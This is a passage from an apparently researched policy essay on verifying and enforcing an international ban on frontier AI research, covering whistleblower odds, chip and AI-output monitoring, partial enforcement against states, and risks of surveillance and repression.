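Scher points out that most AI research now needs both human experts and chips, so inspectors can look for either. If AI systems can eventually do the research themselves, a secret project may need only chips. Interviews and employment records would then reveal much less. In the whistleblower example, replacing a team of fifty with five people who supervise AI systems would reduce the chance of a report from 64% to 10%.

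A project that used AI systems as researchers would depend more on chips than one that used people, because it would need chips to run the systems as well as to test their ideas. That would help inspectors if the work took a large data center. But according to *The Closing Window*, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. Inspectors would therefore have to find and monitor small clusters that they could otherwise ignore.

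Deleting a model that can do algorithms and efficiency research would not reliably stop its use. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte and are easy to copy, and a government has no way to prove to its rivals that it has destroyed every copy. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends acting before anyone trains such a model.

Scher notes that monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. But inspectors who read what an AI model writes would often read its users' questions too. AI companies already scan conversations for some prohibited uses and could add AI research to the list without much trouble. They would find it much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the scans covered every chip.

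AI was doing part of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI by autumn 2026. By the time an agreement negotiated now takes effect, monitoring researchers might no longer be enough.

### Whether partial enforcement would be enough

A ban could achieve a lot without catching everyone. Frontier research takes large teams, expensive chips and investors who expect a commercial product. A company that couldn't hire openly or sell its next model would have little reason to continue, and students would choose other subjects. Scher and colleagues think legal restrictions would greatly hamper rogue developers, and that a determined intelligence agency would most likely notice a large secret effort. They are less confident about a few people exploring a new paradigm on ordinary hardware.

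The researchers who continued would not be a random selection, however, because a government that thought superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage could pay them well and exempt them from punishment. If research effort at the leading companies fell to between 1% and 10% of its current level, that would be equivalent to keeping 50 to 500 of their 5,000 technical staff. A secret project might need only 150 people, and Luan thought fewer than 150 were qualified to lead frontier development with an enormous budget. The ban could deter as many people as Scher expects and still leave one serious project.

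A secret government project would have to recruit from a small group of people whom other governments were watching, hide its chips, and make discoveries without help from a large research community. It could still succeed if it only had to apply existing methods on a larger scale, or if its AI systems did most of the research.

Suspicion alone might also undermine the agreement, because a government that couldn't verify its rival's compliance might start a secret project as insurance. *The Closing Window* notes that states may refuse to let inspectors examine classified programs, and that even a state with no secret AI project would need a way to show this. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties, which is some precedent for overcoming such mistrust. But AI research may be harder to verify than the number of missiles,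 because a research project may look like any other office.

Countries caught violating the ban would also have to face consequences. The coalition could use sanctions against most countries and, in extreme cases, military force. *The Closing Window* argues that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the halt on others. That is less convincing if the violator is the United States or China, because attacking either could start a nuclear war. The other country might instead leave the agreement and resume its own research.

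Partial enforcement would therefore probably work against companies and most individuals as long as research still needs many people and chips. It would offer much less protection against a determined superpower, and the agreement would depend on both governments continuing to believe that ASI is too dangerous to build.

### Repression and lawful research

Scher warns that these mechanisms could harm legitimate research and that governments could misuse them for political repression and excessive surveillance. He considers whistleblowing minimally invasive, but thinks some other measures would need extreme care. For example, software that monitors a researcher's computer for banned experiments could also show whether she was writing to a journalist.

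To prevent misconduct in interviews, Article IX lets the researcher's home state oversee them, but that would not reassure a scientist who had fled that state. A Chinese dissident working in California might have to answer questions from Chinese officials, and could reasonably fear for her relatives if she refused. The American investigations of scientists with ties to China also suggest that many people would avoid lawful collaborations if inspectors seemed to single out their nationality.

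Inspections could also leak secrets. Auditors from a rival country might learn a company's best training methods or details about a military data center, and so help spread the knowledge the ban is meant to contain. Automated review would reduce this danger if it passed only suspected violations to human inspectors, but every false alarm would still expose lawful work.

The most intrusive measures are not necessarily the most useful. Tracking the whereabouts of thousands of academics would do little to reveal a secret government laboratory if its staff were never among those tracked. Governments could limit the harm from surveillance by relying mainly on whistleblowers, chip monitoring and automated checks at the largest companies, and by requiring a judge's approval to search anyone else. This approach would miss some small projects, perhaps including the kind the ban's drafters fear, where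 a few researchers with ordinary computers might find a new paradigm.
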